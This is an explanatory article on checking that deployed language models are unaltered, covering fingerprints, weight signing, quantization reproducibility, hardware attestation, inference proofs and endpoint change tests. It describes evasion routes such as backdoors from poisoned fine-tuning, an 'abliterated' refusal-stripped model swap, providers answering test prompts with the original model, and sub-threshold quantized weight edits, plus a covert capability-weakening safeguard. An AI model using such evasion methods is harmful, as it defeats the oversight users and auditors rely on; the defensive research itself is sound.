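# Fingerprinting and Selective Unlearning as Integrity Defences for Deployed Language Models

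## What it means for a deployed model to be intact

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Fingerprinting and selective unlearning are techniques for keeping such a model in a known and acceptable state once people rely on it. Fingerprinting examines a model's answers to work out which model gave them. Selective unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while keeping the rest. The two techniques solve different problems, so neither can replace the other.

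A deployed model is intact if it is the approved model, with no unauthorised change. Most customers cannot check this, because they send prompts to an endpoint (the network address of a hosted model) and the provider running the model controls everything that comes back. Providers commonly offer endpoints pinned to a named version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups that rely on the version staying the same: developers who want no sudden regressions in their applications, researchers who want to repeat an experiment, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that it stays deployed.

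### From weights to text

A model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Text goes in and out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For a given input the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

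Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens, "Yes", "Sure" and "No", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 "Yes" rises to 87% and "No" drops below 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero "Yes" is chosen almost every time. The log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability at temperature 1, so for "Yes" it is about −0.41. Some endpoints return logprobs along with the text.

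Asking a model for the same logprobs twice usually gives different values even when nobody has touched the model, so a mismatch doesn't show that it has been changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, over two weeks and saw each token's logprob fluctuate around its average. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different processors.

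How much a tester can do about this depends on access. A tester with the weights (white-box access) can compare files directly or calculate which prompts' outputs a change would affect most. A tester with logprobs (grey-box access) gets several precise numbers from each answer, while one with only text (black-box access) sees just the sampled tokens. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, the same team found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned logprobs, and then only for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. For most hosted models, an outside tester therefore has to work from text.

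### What counts as a change

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, which adjusts the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Pruning removes some of the weights, usually by setting them to zero.

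All of these can be routine maintenance or the means of an attack. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and an attacker can install one by fine-tuning on poisoned data. *RESF* (Hu, Bai et al., 2025) gives the example of a face recognition system that works correctly except on people wearing one style of glasses, whom it always identifies as someone the attacker has chosen. A standard benchmark is unlikely to include those glasses, so the scores look normal.

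The output a user sees depends on more than the model's weights. Providers put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text. Sampling code picks the tokens, and routing software decides which server handles the request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists system prompt changes, compiler optimisations and routing errors alongside fine-tuning and quantization, and its method looks for any of them. That breadth suits users, who get the same bad answer whatever the cause. But tampering means any *unauthorised* change to a model or to how the provider serves it, and the output doesn't show whether a change was authorised. A test can at best detect a change, and somebody then has to find out who made it and whether they had permission.

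### Telling a change from noise

An unaltered model's outputs vary, so checking an endpoint is a statistical problem. The tester stores outputs of the approved model as a reference record, then runs a change detection test to see whether later outputs still match it. This is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, and the tester rejects it only if the observed difference would be unlikely under it. To estimate how unlikely, the tester can pool the old and new outputs, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones did. If that happens in 12 of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.012, and a tester who had chosen a cut-off of 0.05 in advance would report a change.

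A test can go wrong by flagging an unaltered model or by missing an altered one. Suppose a test scores how far a model's current outputs are from the recorded ones, and in the laboratory four unaltered copies score 1, 2, 3 and 5 while four altered copies score 4, 6, 7 and 8. A threshold of 3.5 catches every altered copy, a detection rate of 100%, but also flags one of the four unaltered copies, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 5.5 removes the false positive but misses the altered copy that scored 4, so the detection rate falls to 75%.

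The AUC summarises the test without fixing an alarm level. It is the fraction of pairs of one altered and one unaltered copy in which the altered copy has the higher score. Here that is 15 of 16 pairs, an AUC of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it can make a test look better suited to continuous monitoring than it is. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, and at a false positive rate of 1% it would raise roughly 88 alarms about a model that never changed.

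### Three questions

People who ask whether they can trust a deployed model may be asking any of these:

1. Is this the approved model?
2. Does this model descend from mine?
3. Does this model still hold knowledge it should not?

Hu and colleagues separate the first two, calling one tamper detection and the other lineage verification. Researchers call the tools for both "fingerprints", although the two tools need opposite properties. If someone copies a model, fine-tunes it lightly to add a backdoor, and serves the result, a hospital that approved the original needs to know that the model has changed, while the original's developer, who is trying to trace copies, needs to know that it came from their model. No single prompt can do both jobs, because the model's answer would have to change for the hospital and stay the same for the developer.

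Checking whether a model has been altered calls for a sensitive fingerprint, a prompt chosen because the model's answer shifts when the weights change even slightly. An ownership fingerprint, used to establish where a model came from, is a recognisable trait, natural or inserted, that survives alteration. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the ownership task as determining whether a suspicious model derives from a protected source. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) treats fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging (blending the weights of related models) as attacks that an ownership fingerprint has to withstand. A sensitive fingerprint has to expose several of the same operations. An auditor can hold both kinds, but a match on an ownership fingerprint does not prove that the model is unaltered.

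Selective unlearning bears only on the third question. It changes the model, and separate evaluations are needed to find out whether it worked. Even if it worked perfectly on the laboratory copy, a provider could still deploy an older one. A perfect match to the reference record, in turn, shows that the deployed model is the same as the approved one, so it retains any ability the approved model had to explain how to build a weapon.

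### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The best-known breaches so far did not change the model's weights. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had three in 2025. In February, an employee added an instruction to its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that, according to an xAI cofounder, the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users found the instruction because xAI makes the prompt public, and the company then reverted the change.

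On May 14 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that a prompt change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented it.

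xAI attributes the July incident to an update to upstream code, not to a rogue employee. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update pulled in a set of deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted extremist content. xAI experimented with the instructions to find which ones were responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines it identified, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". xAI is the only source for the causes of all three incidents. If its account is right, a comparison of the weight files would have shown no change in any of them.

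Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an accidental case, in which three overlapping bugs affected how the company served its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply. The third was a compiler fault that sometimes made the software drop the most likely token.

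The routing bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share grew only after a routine load-balancing change on August 29. Chauvin and colleagues repeat the often-cited 16% figure when they write that the bugs went undetected for weeks, but the share was that high only at the peak. A small test could easily have missed the bug at first. If the provider routes each fresh prompt independently, an auditor who sends ten prompts has about an 8% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and a little over an 80% chance at the peak. Anthropic says that its own evaluations did not capture the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls limited engineers' view of the bad conversations.

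In spring 2026 a similar problem arose in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt line that capped the length of answers. Anthropic's API, where an outside auditor would most naturally have looked, was unaffected.

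The clearest case of hostile replacement came in November 2026. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) reports that an unauthorised party swapped a model on its hosting service for an "abliterated" copy, modified to reduce or remove refusals, which stayed up for about 53 hours. The company later tested the replacement weights on two sets of harmful requests. Refusals fell from 98 of 100 to 1 on JailbreakBench and from 198 of 240 to none on HarmBench. Two capability benchmarks showed no effect, so a customer watching only the quality of ordinary work would have had little reason for suspicion. An ownership fingerprint would probably also have matched, since the copy was derived from the model it replaced.

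A case from June 2026 is harder to classify. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the model's system card, the safety document published with the release, which lists the methods as prompt modification, steering vectors (which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes LoRA). Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the safeguard to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, and that it apologised and made the limits visible after an outcry. The change was not tampering, because the provider had authorised it and disclosed it in a 319-page document. Yet the affected users were not getting the model they thought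 they were using. Whether integrity failed depends on whose approval counts, and a contract or a regulator has to settle that before any test can help.

### Adversaries and what they control

Accidents aside, a defence makes sense only against someone with particular powers.

| Adversary | Aim | What they control | Question at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting provider | Bill for one model and run a cheaper one | The whole serving system: which model answers each request, at what precision, and what the endpoint returns | Is this the approved model? |
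| Malicious insider | Change the model's behaviour without approval | Whatever their account reaches: perhaps the system prompt or deployment settings, sometimes the weights | Is this the approved model? |
| Compromised supplier | Reach users through a component they never see | One upstream part, such as downloaded weights, a software library or a rented server | Is this the approved model? |
| Model thief | Run or sell someone else's model | A full copy of the weights, any later alteration of them, and the endpoint that serves the copy | Does this model descend from mine? |
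| User seeking removed knowledge | Get answers that the developer tried to remove | Prompts, plus any settings the endpoint exposes | Does this model still hold knowledge it should not? |
| Holder of open weights | Bring removed knowledge back | The weights and unlimited attempts at further training | Does this model still hold knowledge it should not? |

Some providers do substitute cheaper models to cut costs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, and found substitution widespread among the endpoints it examined. These providers also switch the model behind an endpoint over time, so the audit recommends repeating checks daily or every few thousand requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies partial substitution, in which a cheaper model answers only some fraction of requests and no single response reveals it. Honest providers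 serve the same model with different settings, so a test that is too strict will wrongly flag them.

A dishonest provider can also control the answers to the test itself, which an insider or a supplier usually cannot. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) describes a provider that recognises test prompts and answers them with the original model, while ordinary users get the modified one. Hu and colleagues assume that a trusted third party stores and distributes the test prompts, but allow that an adversary may still try to obtain them. The auditor is better placed against an insider or an intruder, because the provider is on the auditor's side and can open its servers for inspection, as Prime Intellect did for itself.

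The model thief also controls an endpoint but has to keep the stolen model useful, which limits how much the thief can alter it. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes a thief who may know that the weights carry a fingerprint but not what form it takes, and who can fine-tune, quantize or prune the model and block prompts that look abnormal.

A user who can only query a hosted model has far fewer ways to recover removed knowledge than someone who has downloaded the weights, because the provider can filter both prompts and answers. Anyone with the weights can avoid these filters and retrain the model in private, with no endpoint for an auditor to monitor, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves.

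## Checking the files and the computation

An operator with access to the servers can check a deployed model more directly than an outside auditor can. The easiest thing to check is the weight file. Checking the machine that loads the file, or the answers that machine produces, takes more work and more cooperation from the provider.

### Hashing and signing the weight file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. In the standard text encoding, "Hello" and "hello" differ by a single bit, yet their SHA-256 hashes begin 185f8db3 and 2cf24dba. SHA-256 reads a file in blocks of 512 bits and mixes each block into a running 256-bit state over 64 rounds. A flipped bit spreads through the state within a few rounds and changes the state that every later block is mixed into, so on average half the output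 bits change. Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows how to find a pair for SHA-256. If one weight among billions changes in its last bit, the file's hash will no longer match the original.

Someone who can replace the weights may also be able to replace a hash stored next to them, so the developer signs the hash with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Sigstore Model Signing and Nvidia's NGC catalogue sign a list of every released file's hash. The check is most useful if it runs each time a server loads the weights. The "abliterated" copy that an intruder placed on Prime Intellect's service must have had a different hash from the approved file, so a check at loading would have exposed it unless the intruder could also disable the check.

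A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed these exact bytes. It is not evidence of what an endpoint runs, because a provider can publish a correctly signed file and load a different one. It also does not cover the system prompt or the serving software, where the Grok incidents and Anthropic's bugs arose. If someone planted a backdoor before release, the developer signs a model that contains it.

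### Quantized copies

People who run open models on their own machines typically download a copy that somebody else has quantized, often in GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, rather than the file the developer signed. Quantization rewrites the weights, so the copy won't match the signed hash whether or not someone has tampered with it. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature only shows where the copy came from.

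Liu and Tsai (2026) study this gap in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. In their threat model, the developer releases clean weights and a cheating third party publishes a quantized file that is not a faithful conversion of them. The obvious remedy is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found 198 with a usable file. For 148 of these, a verifier could in principle obtain the original weights and any calibration data used to guide the conversion. None of the 198 recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings of the conversion software.

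The environment matters because it affects rounding. The software stores weights in small blocks, with a low-precision code for each weight and one scale for each block, and it searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. The search computes expressions of the form a × b + c. Some builds do this in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two candidate scales are almost tied, the extra rounding can change which one the software picks, and therefore the stored codes.

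One compiler setting turns the combined operation off. With that setting, two platforms produced identical files in all four formats that Liu and Tsai tried. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.06%. They also tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. The published descriptions alone were enough to reproduce only one. Once they supplied the build setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on an x86 processor.

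If a verifier can't reproduce the build, the next best check is whether a file differs from an honest conversion by more than honest conversions differ from each other. Two honest builds of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in a common 4-bit format disagreed on 0.22% of the weights, by a median of 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in that part of the model. An attacker who changes a 4-bit code by one typically shifts the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far. Liu and Tsai therefore count the weights that differ from the verifier's own conversion by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

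Even without tampering, between 0.018% and 0.19% of weights exceed that line, depending on the pair of builds. If the verifier knows the pair, the smallest share of tampered weights that the count can reliably reveal is between 0.02% and 0.1%. A verifier who doesn't know the pair has to set the alarm above the noisiest honest pair, and then detects tampering only if it affects at least about 0.2% of weights. Just under two million one-step edits, scattered evenly through 1.1 billion quantized weights, could then pass as ordinary variation. If the verifier knows the pair, that number falls to about 200,000.

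An attacker has no reason to scatter edits evenly, though. Liu and Tsai raised the score of one chosen token by editing only the weights tied to that token, each by less than the threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistics detected the edits. The attack worked on two of three prompts, so a statistical comparison can't establish that a quantized file is unaltered.

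Reproducing the quantized file exactly can reveal tampering, because even a single edit changes the hash. Checking a random sample of blocks is a poor substitute. If an attacker has altered ten blocks out of millions, a verifier has to recompute about 26% of the file for a 95% chance of hitting one of them. Even exact reproduction fails if an attacker has prepared the original weights so that the model misbehaves only after quantization, since a correct conversion reproduces the attack. An operator can avoid much of the problem by doing the conversion in-house, recording the settings, and treating the quantized file as the approved model.

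### Attestation by trusted hardware

A hash check on a provider's server is only as trustworthy as the software that performs it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine's software cannot read or change. Its hardware can sign a statement of what it has loaded, which is called attestation. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how to build a model endpoint on this basis. The chain from the hardware to the weights runs as follows:

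1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor measures (hashes) the operating system kernel and its start-up files, and signs the result.
3. One of those start-up files is a program that checks the disk, which extends the guarantee to the inference software stored there.
4. The inference software hashes the model weights and checks that a given model name always goes with the same hash.
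5. The software creates its own key pair for encrypted connections, so that a customer can confirm that the attested program is the one answering.

Without the last step, a provider could show a genuine report from one machine and answer from another. The model also runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which needs its own TEE and an encrypted channel to the main processor. Nvidia offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.

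The inference software has to be open for inspection, since a hash of unknown code doesn't show what the code does. The weights can stay secret, but then customers can't compute their hash and can only confirm that it stays the same. The guarantee covers only what is measured. If the system prompt arrives from an ordinary server with each request, an employee can rewrite it without changing the attestation report.

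Cai and colleagues measured the overhead with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on one Nvidia H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9%, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, or 16%. With a single request, throughput fell by 15% and the wait rose by 9%. A commercial provider handles many requests at once and charges by the token, so the 2.9% figure is the most relevant. A model too large for one GPU also has to move data between GPUs, which could make the overhead quite different.

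Physical attacks are a more serious worry. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can attach equipment between the processor and its memory and recover secrets that the TEE should protect, in some cases including the attestation key. Anyone with that key can run a different model, sign a report that describes the approved one, and pass the customer's check.

How much this matters depends on the adversary. A remote intruder, or an employee with only software access, can't attach anything to the machine, so attestation remains strong evidence against tampering by either. A cost-cutting provider may own the machine, in which case a valid report shows that the provider is either honest or has gone to the trouble of attacking its own hardware. A customer who needs more assurance could insist that an independent company run the data centre.

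### Proofs of a computation

Unlike attestation, which describes a machine, other methods give evidence about a particular answer. The strongest such evidence is a cryptographic proof. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. It later attaches a proof to an answer, showing that those weights produced it. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

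Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. If a provider claims that C is the product of two large matrices A and B, the verifier can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For n-by-n matrices, this takes on the order of n² steps, while the usual way of multiplying them takes on the order of n³, and a wrong C almost never passes. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) builds on a related but more elaborate method called the sumcheck protocol, and uses lookup tables for the steps that aren't simple arithmetic. The project page, University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives a proving time of 15 minutes per inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

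Papers often describe zkLLM as far slower than it is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, calculated by multiplying 803 seconds by the number of tokens. But the 803 seconds appears to cover a whole input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran the public code on a 2,048-token input and arrived at about 25 minutes for a 32-layer model. Checking a proof is quick. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove an inference by a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to verify it.

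Proofs have since become practical for occasional audits. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved every step of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's computation on a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and cost about 6.4 cents, while generating that many tokens commercially costs around a cent. The proof takes up 135 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

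The drawback is that the provider has to serve a special version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results vary from run to run. On a standard text collection, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A regulator who had approved the original would have to approve the whole-number version separately. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs leak enough to expose a closed model, so Solberg recommends the current system only for open models.

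Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. On one H100, it averages roughly 9 seconds per 1,024-token window when it proves 24 windows together. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the window, and the system doesn't check random sampling.

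### Recomputing an answer

A verifier with a trusted copy of the weights does not need such proofs. It can check an answer by running the model over the prompt and the answer in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that such a pass has three to five times the throughput of generation, while *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model across computers that its organisers did not control, describes checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

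INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025). While generating, the provider records some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. Every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest values in the final hidden layer, which rounding disturbs least, together with their positions. It then finds the polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients, which reduces the record to 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the activations and accepts the answer if they match the record closely enough. An ordinary hash would not work because harmless rounding differences would change it completely.

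In their experiments, Ong and colleagues caught every change of model and every altered prompt without a false alarm. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit precision was narrow, and they expect small fine-tuning changes to be much harder to detect. The method also has a structural weakness, because a provider can write the text with a cheap model, run the approved model over the finished text once, and submit the genuine activations from that run. Those activations come from the approved model reading the text, so they are no evidence that the model wrote it.

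Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to cheat, because the provider has to run the approved model anyway. But by their own figures, reading a text is several times cheaper than generating it, so a provider with a small enough substitute model could still save money.

Their alternative, Token-DiFR, checks how the provider chose the tokens. Many serving systems sample by adding random noise to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it. In the earlier example, the logits for "Yes", "Sure" and "No" are 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1. If the seed gives noise of 0.1, 1.4 and 0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.3, so an honest provider returns "Sure". If quantization has lowered the logit for "Sure" to 0.6, its total is 2.0 and the provider returns "Yes". The verifier records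 a gap of 0.3, the difference between the correct totals for "Sure" and "Yes".

A single small gap could be rounding noise, so the test averages over many tokens. Honest providers matched the verifier on over 98% of tokens. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit quantization from the approved model with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, while detecting lower precision in the model's working memory of earlier tokens typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On one Qwen model that uses only part of its network for each token, the standard version of the test missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 because differences between GPU types hid it. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and detected 4-bit quantization within two tokens, but like TOPLOC it doesn't check sampling.

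Token-DiFR requires no extra work from the provider beyond accepting a seed from the customer and disclosing its sampling method. Without a shared seed, a customer can request answers at temperature zero, which removes the sampling noise, but a dishonest provider could then use the approved model only for those requests. The verifier also needs the weights and the full input, including any system prompt, so for a closed model only the provider or an auditor it trusts with the weights can do the recomputation.

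Random audits let the auditor check only a sample of answers, because the provider doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will choose. If a provider substitutes another model on 5% of requests and the auditor checks 100 random answers, the chance that at least one came from the substitute is 99.4%. The auditor needs a test that works on a single answer, because averaging over a large batch dilutes the evidence. But a short answer may not contain enough tokens for Token-DiFR.

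*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies recomputation to networks in which strangers run the model for one another. Each worker signs a commitment to its activations before it learns which values the verifiers will ask for, and requests to verify look the same as requests to answer, so workers can't easily choose when to be honest. Customers don't need to recompute anything, but they have to trust that most verifiers across the network are honest.

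Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference. They calculate this ratio as the prompt's share of all the tokens, but the verifier also has to process the answer, so 1% is better read as a favourable case than as a general estimate.

| Check | What a pass supports | What it leaves open | What it needs and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file is the one the developer signed | What the endpoint runs, and whether the signed model was clean | A trusted public key; almost no computation |
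| Repeating the quantization | The quantized file is an honest conversion of the original weights | Harmful behaviour already in those weights | Original weights, calibration data and build settings; one conversion |
| TEE attestation | The hardware loaded this software and these weights | Physical attacks, and anything outside the measurement | Suitable chips and open inference software; 2.9% less throughput in the busy test |
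| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights produced this output, within the steps the proof covers | Whether the committed model is the approved one, and whether it is clean | A commitment and a model in a provable form; 41 to 50 times the original computation for Sable |
| TOPLOC | The approved model's activations match on this text | Which model wrote the text, and small fine-tuning changes | 258 bytes per 32 tokens from the provider; one pass by a verifier with the weights |
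| Token-DiFR | A batch of tokens fits the approved model and sampling settings | Rare substitutions, and changes smaller than the noise | A shared seed and a known sampling method; one pass by a verifier with the weights |
| VeriLLM | Verifiers found matching activations | Collusion by most of the verifiers, and changes within the noise tolerance | Signed commitments and a network of verifiers with the weights; about 1% of inference at best |

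## Testing an endpoint without access to the weights

Most customers have neither the weights nor a provider willing to attest or prove which model it serves. They can still send prompts and compare the answers with a reference record, and the source of that record determines what a match can show. If the model is open, a tester can run the published weights and check whether the endpoint serves the same model. For a closed model, the best available reference is the developer's own endpoint. A tester who has only earlier answers from the same endpoint can detect a later change, but not a swap made before the first recording.

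### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the audit as a two-sample test of whether the reference model's answers and the endpoint's come from the same distribution. In the paper's standard set-up, the tester uses 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and samples about ten continuations of each fragment from both the reference model and the endpoint, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens per continuation.

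Counting identical answers would not work, because two honest samples of long text may have no answer in common. The test needs a measure of partial similarity, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares similarity within each set to similarity between the sets. If y and y′ are answers from the reference and z and z′ are answers from the endpoint, it is

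$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Suppose the reference returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the endpoint returns "the dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference answers agree in two positions, and the two endpoint answers agree in one. The four pairs with one answer from each side agree in 2, 0, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1. The estimate is 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1. If both sides served the same model, answers from different sides would on average be as similar as answers from the same side, and the estimate would be near zero. The tester draws many pairs of samples from the reference, or reshuffles the pooled answers, and recomputes the estimate each time to see how far from zero it can fall by chance.

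Because this kernel compares answers position by position, it detects only differences in how often each token appears at each position. For example, the MMD is zero between an endpoint that answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability and one that answers "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels that can separate any two distributions need many more samples. In practice, quantization and fine-tuning usually change the token frequencies too, which the kernel can detect.

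The tester must also decide which differences to allow. Providers commonly serve open models at 16-bit precision, so Gao and colleagues flag an endpoint only if its outputs differ from those of both the full-precision and 16-bit versions.

### Averaging log probabilities

Logprob tracking, from Chauvin and colleagues, needs much less text. The tester sends the letter "x", requests one token of output with the logprobs of the most likely candidates, and repeats the request N times on each of two occasions. An arbitrary prompt is enough because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter weights throughout the model, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated text.

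Endpoints return only a short list of logprobs, so a token may appear in some responses and not in others. The tester fills each gap with the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing token's value can't be higher. The tester then averages each token's logprob over the N responses from each occasion and computes

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

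where n is the number of different tokens seen and the two terms are token i's average logprobs on the first and second occasions. If three tokens average −0.40, −1.60 and −2.50 at first and −0.55, −1.35 and −2.40 later, the differences are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10, and S is about 0.17.

The tester runs a permutation test to check whether 0.17 is large relative to the endpoint's ordinary noise. This involves repeatedly reshuffling the 2N responses and recomputing S each time to get a p-value.

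The method requires logprobs, which 77% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did not return. Providers can also make it more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. The method may also miss a change that acts only later in an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner, because the change may not affect the first token.

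### Finding prompts with tied answers

B3IT (black-box border input tracking), a later method from Chauvin and colleagues, also examines only the first token but needs no logprobs. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token.

Suppose "Yes" and "Sure" are tied and a small change to the weights raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of "Yes" relative to "Sure" goes from 50% to 50.25%, which would take tens of thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, it goes from 50% to 99.995%. If "Yes" had already led by a full point, the model would answer "Yes" at the low temperature both before and after the change. Sampling at low temperature is therefore an extremely sensitive test for small changes to the weights, but it is almost useless unless the prompt produces a tie.

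Chauvin and colleagues prove this in general for small changes. Let h be the direction in which the weights move, J_z the matrix of rates at which each logit responds to each weight, and p the vector of token probabilities at temperature T. How easily the best possible test can detect the change depends on a squared signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\,h^\top J_z^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J_z\,h$$

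The matrix in brackets describes the randomness of the sampled token. If k is the number of tokens that share the highest logit, the phase-transition theorem states that

$$\lim_{T\to 0}\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } k=1\\ \infty & \text{if } k\ge 2\end{cases}$$

The second case requires that the change not move all the tied logits equally, which holds for almost every direction. When a single token has the highest logit, the randomness falls exponentially as the temperature drops, faster than 1/T² grows, so the expression goes to zero. When two tokens tie and their logits respond at rates d₁ and d₂, the expression approaches (d₁ − d₂)²/(4T²), so halving the temperature quadruples it.

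Chauvin and colleagues attribute the tied logits they find to rounding and serving noise. Logits that were exact real numbers would practically never tie. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both round to 20. Serving noise can then change which token is chosen from one request to the next, even at temperature zero.

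Finding border inputs takes only trial and error. The tester sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. This search found at least one border input within 1,000 prompts on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this only to 76%. The search failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the true first token.

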